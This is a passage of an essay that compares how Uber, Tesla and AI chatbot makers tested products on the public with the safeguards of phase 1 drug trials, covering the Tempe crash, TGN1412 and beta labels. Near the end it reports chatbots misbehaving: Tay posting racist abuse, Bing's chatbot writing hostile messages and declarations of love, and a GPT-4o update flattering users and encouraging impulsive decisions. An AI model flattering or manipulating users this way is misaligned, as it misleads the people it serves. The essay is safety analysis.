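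The car's only operator looked away from the road for 34% of the trip. If a second operator had been equally inattentive, but independently of the first, no one would have been watching for about 12% of it (0.34 × 0.34).

### The warnings Uber had

Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two more, someone on foot damaged a stationary test car. The test car hit something in only two incidents. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, an operator who had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle steered into a parked car. None of these incidents was a direct warning that a test car might kill a pedestrian.

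On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller described a much worse record in an email warning about the car program. Miller was head of Uber's self-driving truck operations, according to Fortune (2018). *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the email went to the division's head, other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology, and complained that Uber rarely fired operators who repeatedly broke the rules. By his count, a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and the fleet hit something about every 15,000 miles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

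Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone, but Uber's list averages about two a month. The most likely explanation is that the two counts covered different things. The list Uber gave the NTSB included only cars in autonomous mode, while Miller may have counted all damage, including damage people caused while driving manually.

Miller recommended putting two people back in each car (The Verge Today, 2018), which might have saved Herzberg. Smart Cities Dive lists a car that drove on the sidewalk among the incidents he thought Uber had not promptly investigated. He also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles. That figure is hard to reconcile with Vasquez's last trip, on which she had not intervened for 19 minutes, but easy routes may have needed far fewer takeovers than the average.

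The email is less damning than its timing suggests, because five days is a short time to restaff a fleet, though long enough to take it off the road. An earlier episode is more revealing, if the account is accurate. According to Packt, Miller reported a near-crash in November 2017, urged the car team to investigate, and was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". That reply treats near-crashes as routine, which is an example of normalization of deviance. Miller was criticizing another team's program and left Uber the same month he sent the email, so he may have judged the program too harshly. But the NTSB later reached much the same conclusions about operators, oversight and the lack of a second person in the car.

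The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had a technical system-safety team but no operational safety division, and no written procedure for managing the risks of road testing. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Without these safeguards, the division had to rely on the company's general norms, including "We make bold bets. Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter."

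Uber wrote those norms for a company that also delivered food and matched truckers with freight. A failed food-delivery scheme mainly harms investors, but a failure on a public road can harm people who had no part in the bet. The norm also assumes that someone studies each failure, because a company doesn't learn from a near-crash if it just calls it normal. Miller said no one had done that in November.

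Uber also could not plausibly have said that a death was bound to happen by then. Fifty thousand trips around an 11.2-mile loop come to 560,000 miles. At the 2025 US traffic death rate, the chance of killing anyone over that distance is about 0.6%. The chance was higher for the whole program because Uber's cars drove elsewhere too, but a 50% chance would have required tens of millions of miles.

### What Uber changed afterwards

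Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. It resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Comparing the new arrangements with the old ones is a good way to test the reasons Uber had given.

The incompatibility that led Uber to switch off Volvo's braking was real but fixable. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority if both tried to brake. The fix took at most nine months, while the fleet was idle, and Volvo's pedestrian braking stayed on at all times when testing resumed. Instead of testing without Volvo's system before the crash, Uber could have waited or given its own software the abilities it had taken away.

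Uber also shortened the one-second delay in stages and then dropped it. It let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften a crash, and raised the jerk limit fourfold. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it had tested the change only at up to 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops from 25 mph in about 9 meters and from 45 mph in about 29, so a false alarm at the higher speed is far more dangerous to the people behind. A slower car's sensors also have more time to identify an object. Uber's result therefore shows that it could have tested without a delay by driving more slowly, but not that the delay was unnecessary in Tempe.

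Two people now rode in every car. When the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours per shift in that seat. Uber had earlier presented the tablet as making the second person unnecessary, but it now used both.

The software now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of general safety, because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it had been studying for months. Uber had already planned some of the technical changes by March 2018, so it probably knew about at least part of the problem while the cars were on the road.

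Radar interference and false alarms did shape the design, so in that sense Uber's reasons were more than rationalizations invented for the press. But they never led Uber to compensate for a lost safeguard by driving more slowly, choosing an easier route or running fewer cars. Instead, Uber relied on the operator each time, then gave her more to do and took away her partner.

### What the NTSB concluded

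The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate means to address their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department, which required no application for tests with an operator on board.

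The NTSB's "probable cause" does not rank the factors in this list by blame, and by law the agency does not assign fault. This is easy to overlook because prosecutors later charged the operator. The individual findings are more critical of Uber than the headline suggests. The agency found that Uber made testing on public roads riskier by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it, and by not having the car brake when a crash was unavoidable. It also found that Uber's poor oversight did more damage once the cars no longer had a second operator.

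The NTSB accepted that developmental software has limitations and that people should expect it to fail. It reasoned that the danger of those failures depends on the safeguards around the software. By that reasoning, which applies to any unfinished product, Uber could fairly say it had expected its software to misread a pedestrian eventually, but that expectation would strengthen the case for keeping the other safeguards.

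The agency credited Uber for its later changes and recommended that it finish building a safety management system, a formal company-wide method for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected this to take four to five years. In his separate statement, Landsberg refused to call the crash an accident, since accidents are unforeseeable. He wrote that the sequence of events "was predictable except for the exact time and place".

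## How drug trials handle harm they expect

A drug company can't start a human trial without a formal safety plan, whereas Uber tested its cars on public roads without one. The trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, has to write down which harms it foresees and how its staff will watch for them. A regulator and an ethics committee then have to approve the plan. Doctors can therefore run studies in which they expect to hurt some participants, and most people accept this because of the limits on what the doctors may do.

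Some of these limits are recent. First-phase trials in the UK became regulated only in May 2004, according to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*.

### From animals to the pharmacy

Researchers usually first test a drug on at least two species of animals. They look for the highest dose that does no visible harm, and the sponsor sets the first human dose at a fraction of that dose. A more cautious method starts from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people.

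Phase 1 trials typically involve a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and test how the body handles the drug and what dose it tolerates. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. This resembles a staged rollout, except that the sponsor must use the results of each phase to justify the next.

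In trials that compare treatments, ethics committees look for equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Without equipoise, doctors would knowingly give some patients the worse treatment. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that a doctor who suspects one treatment is better can still take part, as long as the profession as a whole is divided.

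The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, shows why doctors should take this uncertainty seriously. Many were already prescribing encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and assumed that this saved lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. An independent monitoring board, which could see the results as they came in, had the researchers stop both drugs early.

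These boards use stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for halting a trial. A board that checks its data often enough will eventually see a large difference by chance. If it checks five times and applies the usual 5% threshold each time, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds for the early checks.

Equipoise can't justify giving an untested drug to healthy people, because they have no illness to treat. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* describes the goal of such trials as "precisely to induce harm in healthy volunteers", though most of that harm is mild and brief. The case for these trials depends on low risk, the volunteers' consent, and the value of the results to later patients.

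After approval, drug companies must keep looking for side effects that did not appear in the trials, as Kahn and Vanian (2022) explain in *What a Bristol-Myers project to monitor off-label prescribing says about future uses*.

### Raising the dose until patients suffer

Cancer researchers plan for harm more openly than anyone else in medicine. In a traditional first-phase cancer trial, they raise the dose until patients develop toxicity too serious to go further. The usual method is the "3+3" design:

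1. Give three patients the same dose and watch them, usually for three or four weeks.
2. If none has serious toxicity, give the next three patients a higher dose.
3. If one does, treat three more at the same dose, and go higher only if none of the new three is affected.
4. If two or more patients at one dose have serious toxicity, stop raising the dose and go back to the one below.

Suppose a dose seriously harms 30% of patients. The chance that the first three all escape is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that exactly one suffers is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441, and the next three must then all escape. The chance of moving on to a still higher dose is therefore

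0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 ≈ 0.49.

| Share of patients the dose seriously harms | Chance that researchers go higher |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

A rule that allows this half the time still gives researchers another chance to stop at the next dose. If that dose harms 50% of patients, the trial has only about an 8% chance of moving past both doses. The rule can also stop a trial too early. If four doses in a row each harm 10% of patients, researchers have about a one-in-three chance of stopping at one of them, and may then settle on a dose too low to help.

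The patients in these trials usually have advanced cancer and few other options, so they have more to gain than a healthy volunteer, though often not much. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pools 170 trials involving 4,604 patients. The cancer responded to treatment in 10.3% of the children, and the drugs killed 2.1%. For solid tumors, the response rate was only 3.2%, and a response isn't a cure. The disease is usually the greater danger, however. *Safety and outcome of children, adolescents and young adults* covers nine years of early trials at one center, where 121 of the treated patients died, 114 of them from their disease and two from a drug's toxicity.

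The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began pushing for alternatives to the 3+3 design in 2021 through Project Optimus. Researchers developed the 3+3 design for chemotherapy, assuming that a higher dose kills more of the tumor. But many newer drugs block a particular molecule, and once they have blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose adds side effects without much benefit. Patients may also take these drugs for months or years, so a few weeks of observation miss harms that develop slowly. The FDA now wants companies to compare several doses, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them. When it approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib in 2021, it required the manufacturer to test a lower dose.

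Statisticians also dislike the 3+3 design because it ignores most of the data. With the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley and colleagues introduced in 1990, researchers update their estimate of the risk at every dose as results come in.

### How often healthy volunteers get hurt

The best-known estimate comes from a 2015 BMJ paper by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who analyzed 394 non-cancer trials that Pfizer ran at its three test units between 2004 and 2011. Penn Today reports that 34 of the 11,028 participants (0.31%) had a serious adverse event, which usually means one that threatens life, causes disability or requires a hospital stay. The researchers attributed 11 of these events to the drug, seven to study procedures and 16 to neither. No one died or suffered lasting disability because of a drug. Nearly two-thirds of participants had some adverse event, but 85% of the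 events were mild.

A more recent paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, reports 15 serious adverse events among 3,194 participants, or 0.47%, in 65 trials at a unit in Leeds, England, from 2016 to 2021. This rate is close enough to Pfizer's that the difference could be chance. Trials that gave a drug to people for the first time had fewer adverse events than the rest, perhaps because they start with low doses.

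About one participant in 1,000 in the Pfizer trials had a serious event caused by the drug. *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 150,000 volunteers in first-phase trials in 2021. If Pfizer's rate held across all such trials, there would be about 150 serious drug reactions a year, so the industry can expect them even though any one volunteer is very unlikely to have one.

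However, Pfizer's record may be better than average. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes a 1984 survey in which drug companies reported serious reactions in 5 of 18,671 cases at their own units, but in 9 of 8,753, including one death, in trials they paid contractors to run. These numbers are small and self-reported, but outside contractors also ran the two trials that did most to change European rules.

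### TGN1412: six men in one hour

On March 13, 2006, the contract research company Parexel gave TGN1412, a new antibody, to six healthy men and a placebo to two others at a private test unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. The German company TeGenero had developed the antibody to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It activated T cells, which help direct the immune response, and TeGenero expected it to act mainly on those that calm the immune system.

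Staff began at 8:00 and treated a volunteer every ten minutes, and the sixth man received the drug at 9:00. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion. The first man probably felt nothing until about 8:50, when staff were already treating the fifth. All six had back pain within 95 minutes, so a two-hour gap between volunteers would probably have limited the injuries to one man.

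By midnight, all six had failing lungs and kidneys and needed intensive care. They stayed there for 4 to 21 days, and all survived. Two years later, according to Bonate and colleagues, all six had memory problems, and one had lost parts of his fingers to gangrene.

The men had suffered a cytokine storm, in which immune cells flood the body with signaling proteins. TeGenero had foreseen this kind of harm. A letter to the ethics committee on TeGenero's letterhead described the risk as "considered to be low, although it cannot be completely excluded". Its brochure for the doctors called for "appropriate counter-measures" but named none. The Royal Statistical Society also found that a draft of the volunteers' information sheet mentioned cytokine release. After the committee asked for simpler language, TeGenero and Parexel deleted the term.

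The plan required 14 days between dose groups but set no minimum interval between the people in each group. Neither the UK medicines regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned this. The Society's working party saw no compelling reason to treat six people at once, apart from speed, cost, convenience and slightly tidier data. The protocol also required blood samples to go to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results as the men got worse.

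The starting dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight looked very cautious, since monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much. But the immunologist Peter Lachmann, who wrote a chapter of the Society's report, found no measurement of how strongly the antibody bound to its target in either species. The monkeys stayed healthy, but two of their cytokines rose about ninefold at one dose and 18-fold at a higher one, which was a hint of trouble. The journalist Brian Deer later reported that the volunteers had received the drug on average 15 times faster than the monkeys.

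Four days after the trial, TeGenero's chief scientific officer said the company was "shocked" and that laboratory tests had shown no safety problems, according to DW's *German Company Apologizes to Victims of Disastrous Drug Test* (2006). TeGenero also apologized. Parexel called the reactions unforeseen and extremely rare, and said it had followed best practices.

Parexel was largely right about procedure. The regulator found no fault in how the drug was made and confirmed that Parexel had followed the approved protocol, but the protocol itself was the problem. The reaction is also hard to call "unforeseen", because TeGenero had named it in writing, even if nobody expected it to be so severe.

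The government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which concluded that the laboratory and animal testing was at fault even though it had met the rules (reported in Pharmafile, *Closer scrutiny for high-risk clinical trials*, 2006). One of the group's 22 recommendations was to give the first dose of a high-risk drug to a single person and wait before dosing anyone else.

The Royal Statistical Society illustrates the value of waiting with an imaginary researcher called Smith. Smith is 99% sure that a drug harms one person in 1,000, but sees a 1% chance that it harms 80% of them. The chance that the first volunteer has a reaction is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.9%. If that volunteer does react, Smith should become 89% sure that the drug is the dangerous kind. The chance that the next volunteer reacts then jumps to

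0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.001 ≈ 71%.

One injury can therefore teach a great deal, but only if the next person hasn't had the drug yet.

Waiting for statistical significance after an injury like this would also be a mistake. Everyone was certain that the drug was to blame, because salt water doesn't cause organ failure, yet the statistical evidence was only moderately strong by the usual standard. If the drug had done nothing, the chance that all six sick men would be the six who received it was 1 in 28, or 3.6%.

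### BIA 10-2474: the sixth dose

In January 2016 the contract company Biotrial was testing the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, for the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules, and Bial hoped it would relieve pain. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that healthy volunteers had already taken single doses of up to 100 mg without a serious reaction. Biotrial then moved on to repeated doses, and the six volunteers in the highest-dose group took 50 mg a day, for a total of 250 mg each after five days.

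On the evening of January 10, after his fifth dose, one of the six fell ill and Biotrial sent him to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man's condition got much worse, and Biotrial stopped the trial later that day. He died on January 17. The other five also went to hospital, several of them with neurological symptoms.

The French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, blamed Biotrial for treating the other participants without first finding out how the sick man was, for not telling them about him so that they could reconsider, and for being slow to alert the French drug regulator. A scientific committee set up by the regulator criticized the doses, which went far beyond what was needed to block nearly all of the enzyme.

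Bial said it had followed international good practice. Biotrial disputed the inspectors' findings, saying that it had followed the rules and that nobody could have known on the first evening how serious the man's illness was. That may be true, since healthy people sometimes fall ill by coincidence, but the uncertainty was a reason to wait. Postponing one dose until someone had called the hospital would have barely affected the trial, and the man had become ill while taking more of the drug than almost anyone before him.

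The animal studies gave a less clear warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, notes that several animals died as researchers raised the dose, and that some had poor coordination and weakness even below toxic doses. Deaths at high doses are not unusual, because toxicologists look for the dose that does harm. The coordination problems at lower doses deserved more attention because the drug acts on the brain.

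Other companies halted their own trials of FAAH blockers. After nearly 18 months, US and European regulators concluded that this drug caused the harm by acting on something other than its target, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar injuries.

### What European regulators changed

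In 2007, the year after the London trial, the European Medicines Agency advised sponsors to use sentinel dosing, which means giving the drug to one volunteer in each group and observing that person before treating the others. The agency left the length of the wait to the sponsor, who usually chooses at least a day. It revised its guidance in 2017, after Rennes. The sentinel group became two people, one on the drug and one on placebo, and sponsors also had to use sentinel dosing in trials of repeated doses. Researchers had to review all the available data before raising the dose.

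The 2017 guidance also included model stopping rules, under which researchers should stop if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe reactions.

Bonate and colleagues, writing for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, think Europe has gone too far. They want sponsors to use sentinels for risky drugs, such as those that work in a new way, but not for slight variations on approved ones. They also point out that a sentinel reveals only common harms. If a drug seriously harms 10% of people, one treated sentinel has a 10% chance of revealing it, and six treated volunteers have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶). A clean first day might give researchers false confidence.

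This objection is fair. A one-day wait would have revealed nothing in Rennes, because the first man took five doses before he fell ill. The stopping rule would have been more useful there because it would have spared five people their sixth dose, although no one knows how much damage the first five doses had already done.

### Would we accept this from a drug company?

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address the safety challenges of AI. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi responded with a satire in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Mizrahi imagines a company called XPharma that says the same about XDrug, a drug with known safety problems. XPharma urges the public to start taking its products early, so that everyone can get used to them while the company is still improving them. Mizrahi argues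 that nobody would take this seriously, and that technology companies should likewise have to test their products on informed volunteers before releasing them to everyone.

The satire is effective mostly because XPharma leaves out the limits found in real drug trials, which are also gradual and iterative. If XPharma had promised to treat three patients, wait a month and stop if two fell seriously ill, it would have been describing an ordinary cancer trial. So Mizrahi's example is a good argument against gradual release without limits, but it doesn't discredit learning from gradual release in general.

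Regulators approve drugs whose rare harms are still unknown, since no trial is large enough to find them all, and defenders of early release cite this in reply to critics. But by the time a drug is approved, its sponsor has shown in controlled trials that it works and has a legal duty to keep looking for harm. A beta's maker may not have shown that its product works, and may have no duty to look for harm after release.

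Another reply is that delay leads to deaths. The Royal Statistical Society accepts this for drugs. Researchers could make first trials almost free of risk by raising the dose in tiny steps, but this would add several years to a drug's development. The Society also noticed that some newspapers had attacked officials for being slow to recommend the breast cancer drug Herceptin, then condemned hasty research after the TGN1412 trial. The argument about delay is much stronger for a cancer drug than for a chatbot that drafts emails.

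*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a personal blog post, estimates that safety testing and quality assurance make up 50 to 90% of the cost of developing a drug. But much of that money also pays for testing whether the drug works, which its maker would want to know anyway.

The most distinctive reply is that companies can withdraw software faster than drugs. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, whereas the doctors in London had no quick way to get the antibody out of the men's blood. That speed helps, but only once somebody has noticed the harm. Until then, every use adds to the expected number of people harmed.

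Suppose a chatbot seriously harms someone once in a million conversations and has 10 million conversations a day. If the company takes three days to notice, the expected number of people harmed is 30, and switching the chatbot off in a minute rather than an hour makes almost no difference. A company that releases a product to millions of people at once repeats the mistake of the London trial, because everyone is exposed before anyone reports harm.

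A low average risk can also be misleading. The Society imagines a trial that is too dangerous because the drug has a 1 in 5,000 chance of seriously harming its only volunteer. If the sponsor adds a second volunteer and decides at random who gets the placebo, each person's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but the expected number of injuries stays the same. Similarly, a company can lower its beta's average risk by signing up many people who use it only for harmless tasks.

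Public betas vary a great deal, but a typical one compares with a first-phase drug trial roughly as follows:

| Safeguard | First-phase drug trial | Typical public beta |
|---|---|---|
| Testing beforehand | Required, in animals and cells | Usual, but the company chooses the tests |
| Outside approval | A regulator and an ethics committee can refuse | Seldom needed |
| Small first group | A few people at each dose | Only if the company also stages the rollout |
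| Wait before exposing more people | Part of the plan | At the company's discretion |
| Comparison group | Often a placebo group | Easy to arrange, but not usually set up to measure harm |
| Consent | A form describing specific risks | Terms of service and a label; nothing for bystanders |
| Stopping rule | In the plan before the trial starts | Seldom public or binding |
| Independent monitoring | Common in large trials, less so in small early ones | Rare |
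| Withdrawal | Staff can stop dosing but can't undo a dose | Fast, if the company runs the software itself |
| Monitoring after wider release | A legal duty | Often detailed, but mainly for the company's own use |

The London trial had most of the safeguards in the middle column, and six men still nearly died, so the safeguards work only if people check the details carefully. But a software company could adopt several of them with little extra work. Rollouts like the one Google offers app developers choose the first users at random, so the people still on the old version already form a comparison group. The company would then need to decide which harms to count, and give someone outside the product team access to the data and the authority to halt the release.

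## What beta and preview labels do for AI products

A software company can call a product a beta without adopting any of the safeguards of a drug trial. The label can still do four things:

- inform users that the product is unfinished and, ideally, how it fails
- limit access to certain people or certain uses
- lower the standard by which customers, reviewers and regulators judge a failure
- shift responsibility to the user, who has agreed to check the product's work or step in when it goes wrong

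To inform users and limit access, a company has to find out how its product fails, describe those failures in words that may scare off customers, and turn some people away. But it can lower the standard it is held to and shift responsibility just by labeling the product "beta".

A test version on a developer's spare machine need not meet the standard of a hospital's record system, and a trained tester can fairly take responsibility for watching a product closely. Asking for leniency becomes a problem when a company has told users little about the product and hasn't limited its use. Gmail did roughly this in its last years as a beta, though little was at stake.

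### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Beta"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla released the first beta for city streets in October 2020 to a select number of "expert and careful" US drivers, according to Autocar's *Tesla releases early 'Full Self-Driving' mode with strict warning*. In the accompanying notice, Tesla warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time." In the longer text that Edmunds reproduced, Tesla also told drivers not to become complacent and to use the beta only if they would pay constant attention.

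Tesla's warning was unusually frank, but it didn't tell drivers which mistakes to expect. Drivers who know that a car tends to misjudge stop signs can take special care there. Without such details, they have to watch everything all the time, which people are bad at, as Uber's tests in Tempe had already shown. Uber had at least paid its vehicle operators and trained them on a closed course. Tech Brew (2020) reported that Tesla drew criticism for using untrained customers as testers and was about to raise the price of FSD to $10,000.

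Tesla did limit access to the beta at first, and later admitted drivers according to a safety score calculated from their driving. In November 2022 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that anyone in North America who had bought the option could have the beta. The counts below come from Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) and from a federal investigation described in KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

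| Date | Name in use | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | FSD Beta | A small, selected group |
| February 2023 | FSD Beta | 362,758 that had the beta or were about to get it |
| October 2024 | FSD (Supervised) | About 2.4 million with FSD |
| March 2026 | FSD (Supervised) | About 3.2 million with FSD |

Tesla reported the 2023 figure because it was recalling all of those cars. NHTSA had tested the beta and found "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" (Michigan Public, 2023), evidently without being more lenient because of the beta label. The software could drive through an intersection on a yellow light about to turn red, stop too briefly at stop signs, misjudge speed limit changes, or go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla disputed the analysis and said it knew of no related injuries or deaths, but it agreed to fix the problems with a software update.

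On the recall form, Tesla had to identify any warning that might precede the defect. It answered that FSD Beta reminds drivers of their "constant supervisory responsibility", which customers accept before first using it, and that drivers might also notice that they need to intervene. None of this would warn a driver that the car was about to go straight from a turn-only lane. By then anyone who had paid could use the beta, so the label did almost nothing to limit access. It also did little to inform drivers, because the warning was still general, but it shifted responsibility to them for whatever went wrong.

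### From "Beta" to "Supervised"

Regulators objected much more to "Full Self-Driving" than to "beta". In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot", used for its older driver-assistance product, and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website had also described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla later changed the name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

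The California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's earlier marketing terms were misleading and unlawful, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its license to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept its license, the DMV reported in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

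"Supervised" is a better label than "Beta" because it describes what drivers must do rather than how far development has progressed. It also places responsibility on the driver more plainly than "Beta" did. But the name still begins with "Full Self-Driving", and other messages from Tesla weaken the warning. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that Tesla's chief financial officer had reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person.

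The letter also criticized how Tesla counts crashes. For its safety statistics, Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. If FSD steers a car into danger and the driver takes control ten seconds before the collision, Tesla counts it as a crash without FSD, which again shifts responsibility to the driver.

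### Fatal crashes up to late 2026

In November 2023, two vehicles collided on a freeway near Rimrock, Arizona. Two people got out of a third vehicle to help direct traffic, and a Tesla hit and killed one of them, a 71-year-old woman, KQED reported. She was a bystander, so she could not have seen any label or on-screen warning.

The crash is one of nine in poor visibility that NHTSA has been examining. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and glare or dust can blind them. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes the agency reviewed either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla reported the Arizona death to the agency on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference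 in three of the nine crashes. The agency treats FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised) as one system despite the name change.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covered 58 reports, including some of cars turning or going straight from the wrong lane, which is close to one of the faults the 2023 recall was supposed to fix.

Two crashes on Interstate 80 in California in October 2026 show how much now depends on the driver. Late on October 13, a Tesla drove past flares and cones and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. At about 2:35 a.m. on October 22, a Tesla in Vallejo hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was apparently trying to cross the freeway on foot.

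*Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a California Highway Patrol social media post about the crash. Dashcam video put the car's speed at 70 mph and showed it braking and steering left before its right front corner hit the man. At least one other vehicle then hit him. The evidence that FSD was on is the 26-year-old driver's statement, and the patrol did not specify whether he or the software had braked. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 70 meters to stop from that speed, so an alert human driver might well have hit the man too. Police did not cite the driver at the scene, but prosecutors could still charge him.

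Other deaths are harder to attribute. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports the death of an 82-year-old in New Jersey, and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash in the same state. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a driver died in Mesa, Arizona, when another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway, weeks after a nearly identical death in Florida. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more cases found in federal filings.

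Tesla's records show that driver assistance was on in all of these crashes, but the public versions don't distinguish Autopilot from FSD. Tesla regularly asks NHTSA to withhold crash details as confidential business information, and Senator Markey's office says no other company regularly does this. One of the better arguments for a public beta is that others can learn from the failures the public puts up with. Withholding the details undermines that argument, because the public should at least be able to find out what failed.

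### Four early chatbots

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot it described as an experiment in conversational understanding. Within a day, users had taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility for the oversight, while also calling the attack coordinated.

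Meta's public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, ran for three days in November 2022. Meta warned on the demo's website that language models make things up, and told users in capital letters never to follow a model's advice without checking it. Scientists soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, including a history of bears in space. When Meta withdrew the demo, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed users for the failure Meta had foreseen, complaining that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

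OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica's launch and called it a "research preview". It had the same fault as Galactica, which OpenAI acknowledged by listing "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" among its limitations in the announcement. Altman soon added that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". More than a million people signed up within five days, and OpenAI began selling subscriptions two months later.

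ChatGPT probably survived and Galactica didn't because of what their makers had promised. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for summarizing research and writing scientific articles, so invented facts defeated its purpose. OpenAI promised much less, and people judged ChatGPT by what it could do. A modest label can considerably lower the standard people apply to a product, but only if the rest of the marketing is modest too.

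Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot in February 2023 was more limited. People joined a waiting list, and Microsoft warned them that "surprises and mistakes are possible". In long conversations, the chatbot wrote hostile messages or declarations of love, most famously to New York Times journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

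That was too generous to Microsoft. As the writer Gary Marcus pointed out, in November 2022 a user had complained on one of the company's own forums about a rude chatbot called Sydney, which Microsoft had been testing in India. Still, Microsoft responded to the public failures by limiting conversations to five questions each, and later relaxed the limit in steps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

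OpenAI put no beta label on the GPT-4o update it released on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

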